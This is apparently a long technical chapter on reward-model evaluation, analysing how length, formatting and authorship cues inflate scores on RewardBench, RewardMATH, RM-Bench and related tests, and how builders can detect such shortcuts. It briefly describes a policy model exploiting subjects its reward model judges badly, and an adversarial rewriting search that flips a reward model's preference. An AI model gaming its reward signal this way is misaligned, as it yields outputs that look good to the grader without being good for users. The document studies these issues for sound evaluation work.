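A test pair can have the right label and still reveal little about a reward model's judgment. In many published pairs, the correct response also differs from the wrong one in length, layout or author, and a reward model can use these differences as shortcuts. For example, if the correct response is usually shorter, a model that prefers short answers will rank most pairs correctly without checking the content.

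### How much a shortcut can add to a score

Suppose 60% of the pairs in a test carry a cue, such as a shorter chosen response, and a reward model that follows the cue ranks 98% of those pairs correctly. On the other 40% it has to judge the content, and it gets 60% of them right. Its score is

0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 60% = 82.8%.

If the builder removes the cue, the model has to judge every pair on content and scores 60%. If the builder reverses the cue, so that the wrong response is now the shorter one in those pairs, the model gets only 2% of them right and scores

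0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 60% = 25.2%.

The model judges content equally well in all three tests. The 83% score can't show how well, because a model that ignored the cue and judged 83% of all pairs correctly would get the same score.

A shortcut can also make a test rank two models in the wrong order. A second model that ignores the cue and judges 80% of pairs correctly would get the same score on all three tests. It would score 3 points below the first model on the original test, but 20 points above it without the cue and 55 points above it with the cue reversed. Independent label errors, by contrast, only shrink the gap between two models.

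A cue can help a model score well even if it is missing from some pairs or sometimes points to the wrong response. If the chosen response is shorter in three-quarters of pairs, always picking the shorter one scores 75%. Length also predicted many labels in the Australian legal pairs, where short refusals were compared with long answers.

### Human solutions against machine solutions

The best-studied case is the mathematics part of RewardBench. Lambert and colleagues took 447 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The chosen response to each is MATH's reference solution, written by a person. The rejected response is a wrong solution by a fine-tuned version of GPT-4, taken from PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked each step of the model's solutions as right or wrong. Lambert and colleagues kept only problems on which the model made an error, to avoid pairs with two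 correct solutions.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one of these pairs. The problem is to find the smallest positive whole number k for which 240k is a perfect cube. The human solution takes two short steps and reaches 900, which is right because 240 × 900 = 216,000 = 60³. The model's solution takes eight steps, with remarks such as "To start, I want to find the prime factorization of 240". It drops a factor of 2 and ends with 225. A reward model could rank this pair correctly by detecting the missing factor, but it could also do so by favouring fewer steps or a less chatty tone.

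In most pairs, the human solution is shorter because people skip steps that language models spell out. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407. According to *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), critics of RewardBench had pointed out that the correct solutions consistently had fewer steps. The HelpSteer3-Preference team noted that formatting also revealed some answers.

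These 447 pairs also have a large effect on the published results. RewardBench combines them with 984 code pairs into a reasoning score that weights mathematics and code equally, so a shortcut worth 30 points on the mathematics pairs adds 15 points to that score.

To see which differences mattered, Kim and colleagues changed each side of the pairs. They had GPT-4o rewrite the human solutions step by step and replaced the wrong solutions with ones from a pool of other language models. Pairing the original and changed versions of each side gives four combinations, and random guessing scores 50% on each.

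| Reward model | Human vs GPT-4 (as in RewardBench) | Rewritten vs GPT-4 | Human vs other models | Rewritten vs other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-8B | 97.8% | 98.1% | 66.4% | 68.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 98.7% | 87.8% | 73.4% | 67.5% |
| InternLM2-7B | 94.9% | 79.3% | 88.5% | 75.1% |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 89.3% | 98.6% | 27.8% | 68.9% |
| Oasst-1.4B | 95.1% | 20.2% | 79.5% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 66.4% | 65.2% | 88.5% | 88.9% |

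The chosen solution is correct in every column, yet GRM-Llama3-8B's scores ranged from 28% to 99%. It scored lowest when a terse human solution was paired with a wrong but fully explained one from a chat model, and it picked the wrong one nearly three times in four. This looks like the reversed cue in the calculation above. Oasst-1.4B fell from 95% to 20% when only the correct solutions changed, and Kim and colleagues suspect that it was responding to length.

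Rewriting the human solutions did not change Skywork-Reward-8B's score, but replacing the wrong solutions lowered it by about 30 points. The brevity of the human solutions therefore can't explain its score of 97.8%. It may have detected the fine-tuned GPT-4's writing style, or the fine-tuned GPT-4's mistakes may have been easier to detect, which would be a legitimate reason to score well. The four tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

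Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scores each step of a solution and combines the scores, did worst of the six models on RewardBench's original pairs and best on the fully changed ones. A developer who relied on RewardBench would have ranked it below Oasst-1.4B, which scored 29 points higher there but was close to chance on the changed pairs.

Other tests have found cues that favor the wrong response. *RM-Bench* (Liu and colleagues) tested nearly 40 reward models and found that even leading ones averaged only 46.6% accuracy when style worked against the correct response. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues) reports that minor changes to the input sometimes reduced strong reward models' accuracy to well below chance.

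### RewardMATH and its nine wrong solutions

*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardMATH as a replacement for RewardBench's mathematics pairs. Each of its 483 problems has one correct solution and nine wrong ones. The wrong solutions came from 14 language models, according to *Confidence as a Reward* (2025). A reward model scores all ten solutions and gets credit only if the correct one scores highest.

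Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *AceMath* that many reward models that scored above 95% on RewardBench's mathematics pairs scored about 30% or less on RewardMATH.

The two figures are not directly comparable. Guessing scores 50% on a pair but 10% on a set of ten, so 30% is three times the chance score. The larger set is also harder for a good model. If a model had an independent 95% chance of ranking the correct solution above each wrong one, it would rank it above all nine only 63% of the time. In practice the nine comparisons are not independent, because they all involve the same correct solution, and a high score for that solution helps in all of them.

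The 2025 experiments help separate the two changes because one of their tests closely copies RewardMATH's design. The middle column below compares the rewritten correct solution with one wrong solution from the pool, and the last column compares it with nine.

| Reward model | RewardBench pairs | Changed pairs | Nine wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-8B | 97.8% | 68.9% | 20.1% |
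| ArmoRM-8B | 98.7% | 67.5% | 20.5% |
| InternLM2-7B | 94.9% | 75.1% | 37.3% |
| Oasst-1.4B | 95.1% | 50.6% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 66.4% | 88.9% | 59.4% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 10% |

Skywork-Reward-8B lost 29 points when the solutions changed and another 49 when it faced nine wrong solutions instead of one. Counted this way, the larger set accounts for more than 60% of the fall. But guessing also loses 40 points between the last two columns. To allow for this, each score can be put on a scale where guessing is 0 and a perfect result is 100:

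adjusted score = 100 × (score − chance) / (100 − chance).

The model's three scores become 96, 38 and 11. Changing the solutions now accounts for 58 of the 84 points lost, about two-thirds, and the larger set accounts for the rest. The split is similar for ArmoRM-8B.

The order of the two changes also matters. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong solutions follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. A model that ranks 98% of pairs correctly would then put the correct solution first among ten about 88% of the time, so facing nine wrong solutions instead of one would lower its score by only 10 points. A model that ranks 69% of pairs correctly would put the correct solution first about 25% of the time, close to the 20% that Skywork-Reward-8B scored. Facing nine wrong solutions lowered Skywork-Reward-8B's score so much because it already misranked many of the changed pairs.

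Researchers who want a directly comparable figure can draw one of RewardMATH's nine wrong solutions at random for each problem, which brings chance accuracy back to 50%. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* used the data set this way.

RewardMATH also ranked the models differently. Its project page, *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, reports that Oasst-1.4B, one of the top models on RewardBench, scored below Beaver-7B, the lowest-ranked model there. In the 2025 copy of the test, the two scored 7.0% and 7.2%, and both were near 50% against a single wrong solution. The swap matters less than the fact that a model near the top of one test could do no better than guessing on another test of the same subject.

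Language models that rated each solution in turn did even worse on RewardMATH, and most of those outside the GPT-4 family scored close to zero. Most gave all ten solutions the same mark, and a tie for first place earns no credit, so the low scores do not mean that they preferred wrong solutions.

### Why correct labels do not rule out shortcuts

A test set can contain these shortcuts even when its labels are correct. Lambert and colleagues required a manual check of every part of RewardBench, either by themselves or by the people who built the original data. They told the checkers not to skip a pair just because it was hard, since that would make the test artificially easy.

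RewardMATH's project page cites a finding that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K are wrong. That is not the share of reversed pairs in RewardBench, because the chosen response there is always the reference solution. If an annotator had marked a correct machine solution as wrong, the pair would contain two correct solutions. The pair would be reversed only if the reference solution was wrong and the machine's was right.

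The shortcut could even hide pairs in which both solutions are correct. A model that judged only correctness would have to guess on these pairs and would get about half wrong, while one that preferred short human solutions would match every label. High scores on RewardBench are therefore poor evidence that its labels are sound.

Rereading the pairs would be better evidence. If annotators reread 100 of them and agreed with 98 of the labels, the label error rate would be about 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 7%, and a perfect reward model would score about 98%. The shortcut would still be there, though. An annotator who works through the cube problem will confirm that 900 is right, however many steps each solution takes, but a reward model may be able to match the label without working out which solution is correct.

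The four versions of the mathematics pairs illustrate this. The answer to the cube problem is 900 whether a person or GPT-4o writes the solution, so the rewriting should not change the labels. Yet it lowered Oasst-1.4B's accuracy from 95% to 20%.

A builder therefore needs to check for both wrong labels and shortcuts, because fixing one has no effect on the other. Even a perfect judge loses marks when labels are wrong, and a poor judge can do well when a shortcut predicts the correct labels.

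### Which model wrote the response

Builders often try to balance the length of chosen and rejected responses because length is easy to measure, but authorship is a harder shortcut to remove. In several parts of RewardBench, one source wrote every chosen response and another wrote every rejected one.

| Part of RewardBench | Pairs | Author of chosen responses | Author of rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|
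| AlpacaEval Easy | 100 | GPT-4 Turbo | Alpaca 7B |
| AlpacaEval Length | 95 | Llama 2 Chat 70B | Guanaco 13B |
| AlpacaEval Hard | 95 | Tülu 2 DPO 70B | Davinci-003 |
| Refusals | 200 | GPT-3.5 | Dolphin 2.0 |
| Mathematics | 447 | People | Fine-tuned GPT-4 |

These parts contain 937 of the 2,985 pairs, nearly a third of the test. A reward model that recognised each author's style and preferred the right author in each part could rank all 937 correctly without judging any answer. For AlpacaEval Length, Lambert and colleagues deliberately picked two models whose responses were about equally long, at 1,790 and 1,774 characters on average, but knowing which model wrote a response was still enough to predict its label every time.

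Style is less help on RewardBench's adversarial chat pairs, where both responses often have a similar style and the rejected one may answer a slightly different question. Starling-RM-34B scored 96.9% on the ordinary chat section but 57.2% on the hard one, which includes these pairs. Part of the gap comes from real difficulty, because an answer to a similar question is harder to reject than a poor answer from a weak model.

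In the safety section, a refusal is the right response to some prompts and the wrong one to others that only look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored 93% on pairs where it should prefer refusing a dangerous request, but 42% on pairs where it should prefer answering a harmless one. Without the harmless prompts, a preference for refusals would have looked like good judgment about safety.

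A reward model's accuracy can depend on which model wrote the wrong responses. In the 2025 mathematics experiments, InternLM2-7B ranked 88% of pairs correctly when Qwen1.5-7B had written the wrong solutions, but 52% when Gemma 2 27B had. Skywork-Reward-8B's accuracy fell from 85% to 56% with the same change. The larger model's mistakes may have been subtler, or its writing may have been more convincing. A test set that takes all its wrong solutions from one model measures how well reward models handle that model's mistakes.

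The improved pairs also have an authorship cue. GPT-4o rewrote every correct solution but wrote only about 3% of the wrong ones, so favoring its style would still have raised a reward model's score. Kim and colleagues also ran a test in which each problem had three correct and three wrong solutions, with several models writing each kind. Averaged over all nine possible pairs, Skywork-Reward-8B scored 72.5% and ArmoRM-8B 68.6%, slightly higher than on the pairs with GPT-4o's rewritten solutions, so the GPT-4o cue had evidently not inflated their scores much. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B dropped from 88.9% to 78.5%, so it may have benefited from the cue, or the new correct solutions may have been harder for it to evaluate.

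A reward model may also favour responses from the language model it was built from, or from related models, because of their style. Suppose this adds one point to the score of any response from the original model. A correct response by another model that would have led by half a point then trails by half a point. The bonus raises accuracy when the related model wrote the chosen response and lowers it when that model wrote the rejected one. It cancels out when one model wrote both, as in the correctness pairs of Preference Proxy Evaluations.

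The size of this effect probably varies a good deal. Most of the language models in the German medical study overrated their own answers, but those tested on Huang and colleagues' legal pairs showed no extra favouritism. Both studies tested language models as judges, so their results may not apply to reward models that output a number.

### Labels from a related model

A language model that supplies the labels can pass on its own preferences. RewardBench includes 105 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, and GPT-4's ratings determined which response in each pair was labeled better. In the easiest group, the chosen responses were rated 10 and the rejected ones 1. GPT-4 also wrote some of the chosen responses. Lambert and colleagues read all of these pairs and threw out about 10%, which should have removed the obvious errors.

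Reading the pairs helped less when the two responses were close. In the hardest group, reviewers found that most differences were matters of style, such as length, and they kept any label that had some justification. A reward model that shares GPT-4's preferences would match those labels more often than one with different but equally reasonable preferences.

When a labeller and a reward model both favour the same family of models, the effect on the reward model's score is smaller than might be expected. Suppose every pair in a test has one response from family X and one from elsewhere, and each is better half the time. The labeller favours X, so it is right on 95% of pairs when X is better but only 75% when the other response is. A reward model built from family X has the same two rates, while an unrelated one is right 85% of the time in both cases. Both reward models therefore have a true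 accuracy of 85%. If their mistakes are otherwise independent of the labeller's, the related model scores 76.5% against the labels and the unrelated one 74.5%.

The advantage is much larger if the related model also makes the same mistakes on the same pairs, because each shared mistake then counts as a correct ranking. Balancing the responses by author would remove neither advantage. RewardBench's mathematics pairs avoid this problem because their correct answers come from people, but those people also wrote the chosen solutions, which introduced the difference in length.

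## Detecting shortcuts and building harder wrong answers

Builders can look for shortcuts before publishing a test set. They can remove the information a good judge needs and see whether a poor judge still finds the chosen response. They can also change only what a good judge should ignore, such as wording or layout, and see whether the rankings change.

### Judging by style alone

The easiest check is to train a classifier on style alone. The builder measures features such as length and punctuation, trains the classifier on part of the test set to predict which response is the chosen one, and tests it on the rest. All pairs from one prompt should stay on the same side of the split. If style is unrelated to the labels, the classifier should score about 50%. On 500 held-out pairs, its score would rarely fall outside 45 to 55% by chance, so a higher score suggests that style predicts the labels.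 A fixed rule such as "pick the longer response" can also score far below 50%. That is just as bad, because a reward model can follow the opposite rule, as on the Python problems in Preference Proxy Evaluations.

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran this check on 2,830 pairs that test whether reward models can tell what a particular user wants. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both responses in each pair, the chosen one to meet a list of the user's criteria and the rejected one to avoid them. One classifier used only the frequency of each of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", in a response. The other used five measures, including length, sentence length and punctuation. The table compares both classifiers with three models that were not given the user's criteria.

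| Judge | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function words only | 65.0% | 64.5% | 61.4% |
| Five style measures | 62.4% | 63.3% | 64.9% |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 48.5% | 59.0% | 55.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6% | 67.0% | 71.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |

Style alone seems to separate the responses better than Ma and colleagues conclude. They say it cannot do so reliably because neither classifier exceeded 65%, but both did much better than chance, and better than InternLM2-1.8B in every subject. The classifiers also appear to have labelled responses one at a time, which is harder than comparing two. If a classifier's scores for chosen and rejected responses follow two bell curves of equal width, 65% on single responses corresponds to about 71% on pairs, roughly what the better reward models scored.

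This does not show that the reward models used style, since only the classifiers were trained on pairs from this test. Function words can also reflect content, because advice that suits one person may contain "you" more often. But a score of 70% here is little evidence that a reward model can judge more than style. Differences in general quality may have helped too, since people rated the rejected responses 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness and the chosen ones about 4.9.

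A score near 50% rules out only shortcuts that use the features the classifier was given. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, Wu and colleagues found that every chosen solution puts its final answer in a box, while every rejected one puts it under the heading "Answer". A classifier given only counts of function words would miss this difference, but a program that checked for the box would rank every pair correctly. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, reward models' accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%. The heading may also help explain why Skywork-Reward-8B lost about 30 points when Kim and colleagues replaced the wrong solutions in these pairs.

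### Hiding the prompt

Another way to detect shortcuts is to have the reward model score both responses without the prompt. Suppose the prompt asks for the dose for a 70 kg patient at 5 mg per kg, and the responses are "Give 350 mg" and "Give 250 mg". Without the patient's weight, no one can tell which is right. If the reward model still ranks most such pairs correctly, the responses must contain some other cue. High accuracy without the prompt is less worrying when the responses show their working, because "5 × 70 = 300" is a mistake whatever the question was.

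Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, hid the question from reward models for mathematics. In one experiment, a language model wrote 16 solutions to each problem and a reward model chose one. Averaged over four sets of problems, the choice was right 66.5% of the time with the question shown and 66.1% with it hidden. The language model alone was right 64.4% of the time.

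Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly judge whether a solution is coherent, not whether it answers the question. The selection experiment is weak evidence for this, because choosing among 16 solutions added only two points even with the question visible, and worked solutions often repeat the facts of the problem. Separate measurements show that the reward model did use the question when it had one, since its scores changed more when it was given the wrong question, or the right one with different numbers, than when the question was removed.

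*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) rescores responses under a generic instruction, prompts from other items and paraphrases of the original prompt. A generic instruction may be a fairer test than an empty prompt, which may never have appeared in the reward model's training data. The builder should compare rankings rather than scores, because a wrong prompt could sharply lower the scores of both responses in a pair without changing which one ranks higher.

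A test can still contain a shortcut even if accuracy falls to 50% without the prompt. For example, a reward model might give the higher score to whichever response repeats more words from the prompt. Its accuracy would also fall to 50%, because it can't apply that rule without the prompt.

### Paraphrasing both responses

In a paraphrase test, a language model rewrites both responses without changing their meaning, and the reward model ranks them again. A large fall in accuracy suggests that the original wording was helping the reward model choose correctly. Ma and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B rewrite every response in their test. The accuracy of six reward models changed by −2.1 to +0.8 percentage points.

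Changes that small are a good sign, but accuracy can stay level while many rankings change. If 100 of 1,000 pairs go from right to wrong and 90 go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only one point although 19% of the rankings have changed. A builder should report both numbers. The experiment's starting scores also need explaining, because Skywork's 8B model scored 62.0% before paraphrasing, compared with an average of 68.5% in the main results. That difference is three times as large as the biggest effect of paraphrasing.

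Paraphrasing usually leaves length, layout and the order of points mostly unchanged, so a reward model can pass a paraphrase test while relying on any of them. Wu and colleagues tested this with 28 kinds of change to RewardBench, including paraphrases, typing errors and irrelevant phrases at the end of a response. For a reward model they trained in the usual way, paraphrasing lowered accuracy on ordinary chat by 5.0 points and the other changes lowered it by 15.9. A second model, which they trained to give paraphrases similar scores, lost only 1.4 points to paraphrasing but still lost 8.3 to the other changes.

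If nearly every reward model loses accuracy after a change to the test, the original wording probably gave away the labels, but if only one does, that model is probably brittle. The models' ranking can also change. Of the seven numerical reward models that Wu and colleagues tested, the most accurate lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

The rewriting can also make a label wrong. If a pair contains a planted dosage error, for example, the language model might correct it. A program can check that every number is unchanged, but someone should still read a sample for changes in meaning.

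### Counting flips after a surface change

A more controlled test changes one surface feature at a time, for example by removing headings or cutting a polite opening, and counts how often the reward model's preference flips. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, combine the flips with the change in the scores. They edit only the chosen response. Let m be the original margin, the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and let m₁ to m_K be the margins for K edited versions. Then

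sensitivity = (1/K) Σ |m − m_k| + μ × (1/K) Σ F_k,

where F_k is 1 if m_k is below zero and 0 otherwise, and μ sets how heavily a flip counts. In words, sensitivity is the average change in the margin plus a penalty for the share of edited versions that score below the rejected response.

Suppose the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.2, a margin of 0.8. Without headings, the chosen response scores 1.6 and the margin falls to 0.4. In a plainer tone, it scores 0.9 and the margin falls to −0.3. The average drop in margin is 0.75, and one of the two versions now loses to the rejected response, so with μ = 1 the sensitivity is 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25.

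Liu, Miao and colleagues use this number during training, to give less weight to pairs with high sensitivity. A builder who applies it to a test set needs to make some changes:

- F_k is 1 whenever the edited version loses, even if the reward model already ranked the original pair wrongly. A builder should count as flips only the pairs whose ranking changed.
- The first term depends on the scale of the scores, so a reward model with scores from 0 to 100 would look less stable than one with scores from 0 to 1. Dividing by the model's typical margin makes models comparable.
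- A pair with no valid edits gets a sensitivity of zero, the same as a perfectly stable pair. The builder should report such pairs as untested.

It is a warning sign if an edit turns many more correct rankings wrong than wrong rankings right. Suppose that removing headings from the chosen responses in 500 pairs turns 60 correct rankings wrong and 10 wrong rankings right. Accuracy falls by 10 points, so the headings were helping the reward model identify the chosen responses. If the counts were 35 and 35, the model would still be sensitive to headings, but that sensitivity would not be raising its accuracy on the test.

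A finding of low sensitivity applies only to the features the builder changed and the reward model that scored them. When Liu, Miao and colleagues measured sensitivity once before training and kept the resulting weights throughout, the finished model did worse than one trained without weighting. The pairs that mislead a reward model can change even as that model learns, so a builder should repeat the test with several models.

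### RM-Bench

A builder can vary style deliberately and measure its effect instead of trying to remove every style cue. RM-Bench (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) does this for 1,327 prompts in four subjects. GPT-4o generated most of the correct and incorrect responses, but the method for producing them differs by subject.

| Subject | Prompts | Source of the wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | GPT-4o inserted a factual error, and people checked both responses |
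| Mathematics | 529 | One of GPT-4o's own failed attempts, identified with an answer key |
| Code | 228 | One of GPT-4o's own failed attempts, identified with tests |
| Safety, harmless prompts | 157 | GPT-4o refused after receiving overcautious instructions |
| Safety, harmful prompts | 284 | A different model, with its safety training removed, gave a harmful answer |

The paper is inconsistent about some of these counts. Its text puts the number of chat prompts at 183, for example.

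Each response comes in three styles: short, long in plain text, and long with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. GPT-4o wrote the long formatted version first, then removed the formatting to make the plain version and summarised that to make the short one. Three correct and three incorrect versions give nine comparisons for each prompt.

| | Wrong: short | Wrong: long | Wrong: long, formatted |
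|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Correct: long | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Correct: long, formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Normal accuracy is the average accuracy on comparisons in which both responses have the same style. In easy comparisons the correct response has the more elaborate style, and in hard ones the wrong response does. A reward model that ignored style would get similar scores on all three kinds of comparison. A model that always picked the more elaborate response would score 100% on easy comparisons and 0% on hard ones.

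In one example, the correct response states that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave the correct response 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. It gave a longer version of the wrong response 4.66.

The next table lists three of the original results, followed by four that Liu, Miao and colleagues reported in 2026. They trained two Qwen3 models, each once in the standard way and once with their sensitivity weights.

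| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, standard training | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, standard training | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% | 72.2% |
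| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% | 74.2% |

Skywork's model had the highest average in 2024, but its hard accuracy of 46.6% means that a more elaborate style roughly cancelled out the advantage of being correct. On hard mathematics comparisons it scored 28.4%. SOLAR had the opposite bias and did better when the correct response was plainer, but neither pattern is visible in the average. The 2026 models are small, so their scores don't show how the strongest current reward models would do, but standard training on a newer dataset still produces a strong preference for elaborate responses.

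RM-Bench does not remove every cue. On the harmful prompts, about a fifth of the total, the two responses come from different models, and one is a refusal. Reward models did best on safety, where Skywork's scored 95.7%, compared with 54.5% on code. In chat, the long wrong responses are about 15% longer than the correct ones in the same style, so a preference for length slightly lowers scores even in the normal comparisons. Summarising a wrong response could also remove its error. A builder who copies this design should check the labels on all six versions, not just the original two.

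### Matching the chosen and rejected responses

Sampling both responses from one language model, as Frick and colleagues did, removes the authorship cue. Length can still be a cue, because a model may write more when it has trouble with a problem. A builder with many samples can take two pairs from each prompt, one where the correct response is longer and one where the wrong response is longer. Any rule based only on which response is longer then scores exactly 50%.

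If every wrong response to a prompt is longer than every correct one, a builder who matches responses by length has to drop the prompt, and the test loses some of the long, confused answers that a reward model will have to score in use. Padding or shortening responses lets the builder keep the prompt but leaves traces of the rewriting. Even when average lengths are equal, length can still reveal which response is correct, for example if chosen responses are always of medium length and rejected ones are either very short or very long.

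Another way to match two responses is to pair them under two prompts, so that each response is right for one prompt and wrong for the other. *RMGAP* (2026) applies this idea to users' preferences, starting with four responses in different styles and having a language model write a prompt to suit each one. In the dose question, "Give 350 mg" is correct for a 70 kg patient and "Give 250 mg" for a 50 kg patient, so the builder can pair the two responses under both prompts. A reward model that ignores the prompt will get one pair right and the other wrong, whatever cues the responses contain. The method is harder to apply to a flawed legal argument, which may not be a good answer to any question.

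Using several rejected responses, as RewardMATH does, makes it harder for a reward model to succeed by recognising one author's style. A cue in the shared chosen response still affects every comparison, so it helps to have several chosen responses too. Extra rejected responses also add more chances for label errors. If each has an independent 2% chance of being correct, a set of nine contains at least one mislabelled response 17% of the time.

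### Selecting pairs that current models get wrong

A builder can also make a test harder by keeping only the pairs where a current reward model disagrees with the label. Like the filter behind Humanity's Last Exam, this selects for wrong labels. Suppose 3% of 1,000 candidate pairs have wrong labels, and the reward model used for selection ranks 90% of pairs correctly, whether or not their labels are correct.

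- Of the 970 correctly labelled pairs, the model misranks 97.
- Of the 30 mislabelled pairs, it ranks 27 correctly, so it disagrees with the label.

The builder keeps 124 pairs, and 22% of them have the wrong label. In general, with label error rate e and accuracy a, the share of wrong labels among the selected pairs is

ea / (ea + (1 − e)(1 − a)).

A better reward model makes this worse. With 97% accuracy, half of the selected pairs would be mislabelled.

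Selection also makes the test depend on the model that did the selecting. The next table shows what four reward models would score on the 124 pairs. The related model makes half of its mistakes on the same pairs as the selecting model, while the unrelated model's mistakes are independent of the selecting model's.

| Reward model | True accuracy on all 1,000 pairs | Score on the 124 selected pairs |
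|---|---|---|
| The one used for selection | 90% | 0% |
| A related model | 90% | 40% |
| An unrelated model | 90% | 73% |
| A perfect model | 100% | 78% |

The first three are equally accurate, but the test makes them look very different, and two of them score below random guessing.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) takes this approach further. A program finds the words that most affect one reward model's scores, GPT-4o rewrites them while trying to keep the meaning, and the process repeats until the model's preference flips. This is a good way to find that model's weaknesses, but it would be an unfair test for comparing models, since the target fails every successful example by design. The paper's definition of a valid example requires that people still prefer the original winner, but the search stops when the reward model's preference changes. Each rewrite can change the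 meaning further, so a person needs to confirm the final pair.

The builder can avoid some of this harm. The 124 selected pairs contain 27 of the 30 wrong labels, so having experts reread only those pairs would find most of the errors in the whole set. The builder can also select pairs using models that will not be tested, or by a known property, as RM-Bench does with style. A random sample of the 876 pairs that the filter rejected helps estimate overall accuracy. If a reward model scores 60% on the corrected hard pairs and 95% on that sample, and the hard pairs represent 10% of the original material, its overall accuracy is about 91.5%.

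## Whether test scores predict results in use

Some developers use a reward model's test score to learn how well it judges answers in a particular field. Accuracy measures this directly, provided the labels are sound and the test pairs resemble the answers the model will judge. Others use the score to choose a reward model for training a language model, in which case accuracy is only a forecast of how good the trained language model will be. Best-of-N selection falls between these two uses, because the reward model judges a fixed set of answers but only its top choice matters.

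The direct way to check whether test scores predict results in use is to train language models with several reward models and compare the results. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that this is expensive and noisy. Also, if training and the final evaluation both rely on people's approval, the same mistakes can affect both.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

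Frick and colleagues ran such an experiment to validate both parts of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the human votes and the correctness pairs. They chose nine popular general-purpose reward models with high RewardBench scores and followed four steps:

1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts.
2. Each reward model scored all the responses. Its favourite became the chosen response, and a random draw from the ranking supplied the rejected one.
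3. The researchers trained one copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method makes chosen responses more likely relative to rejected ones, without scoring any new text during training.
4. Users of Chatbot Arena, a public website, voted between answers from two unnamed models. They cast 12,190 votes in six days.

The table compares the trained models' Arena scores with the reward models' accuracy on PPE's correctness pairs. Each Arena score has a margin of about 10 points either way.

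| Reward model | Arena score after training | PPE correctness | PPE mathematics only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 69% | 79% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 62% | 71% |
| InternLM2-7B | 1204 | 60% | 73% |
| OffsetBias-8B | 1200 | 64% | 68% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 1189 | 61% | 71% |
| None (untrained Llama) | 1178 | | |
| Skywork-Reward-8B | 1176 | 61% | 70% |
| Skywork-Reward-27B | 1173 | 56% | 63% |
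| InternLM2-20B | 1173 | 63% | 70% |
| Nemotron-340B | 1172 | 61% | 65% |

Four of the nine reward models produced no measurable improvement. The best one gained 38 points, enough to win about 55% of votes against the untrained model.

Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between PPE and the Arena results, with accuracy on the human votes as the best predictor. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena results. The figures in the table give correlations of about 0.60 for correctness overall and 0.75 for mathematics.

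These results do not establish that votes are the better source of labels. With only nine models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.95, and a correlation of 0.60 has one of about −0.1 to 0.9. Frick and colleagues also compared many combinations of measure and subject, so the best combinations will look good partly by luck. The negative result for RewardBench covers only models that already scored well on it.

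The outcome was also a popularity vote on the same website that supplied PPE's preference labels, so we would expect those labels to predict it. When the researchers adjusted the Arena scores for style, the correlations with preference labels fell slightly, but those with correctness labels did not change. A medical developer would need an outcome that does not depend on laypeople's votes.

A reward model's accuracy in its weakest subjects predicted results in use better than its average accuracy did. When Frick and colleagues gave most weight to each model's lowest-scoring categories, the correlation between accuracy on human votes and results in use reached 0.80. They suggest that a language model in training can exploit any subject that its reward model judges badly.

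### How RewardBench 2 gets its labels

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to RewardBench, and tested how well its scores predict results when reward models are used for selection and for training. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unpublished questions from real users, so reward models are less likely to have seen them in training. Outside one subset, each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%.

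| Subset | Prompts | Wrong responses | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Natural errors, and errors that models made on instruction | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Natural failures | A program checked a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Mathematics | 183 | Natural errors | Majority answer from several models, then a manual check of every item |
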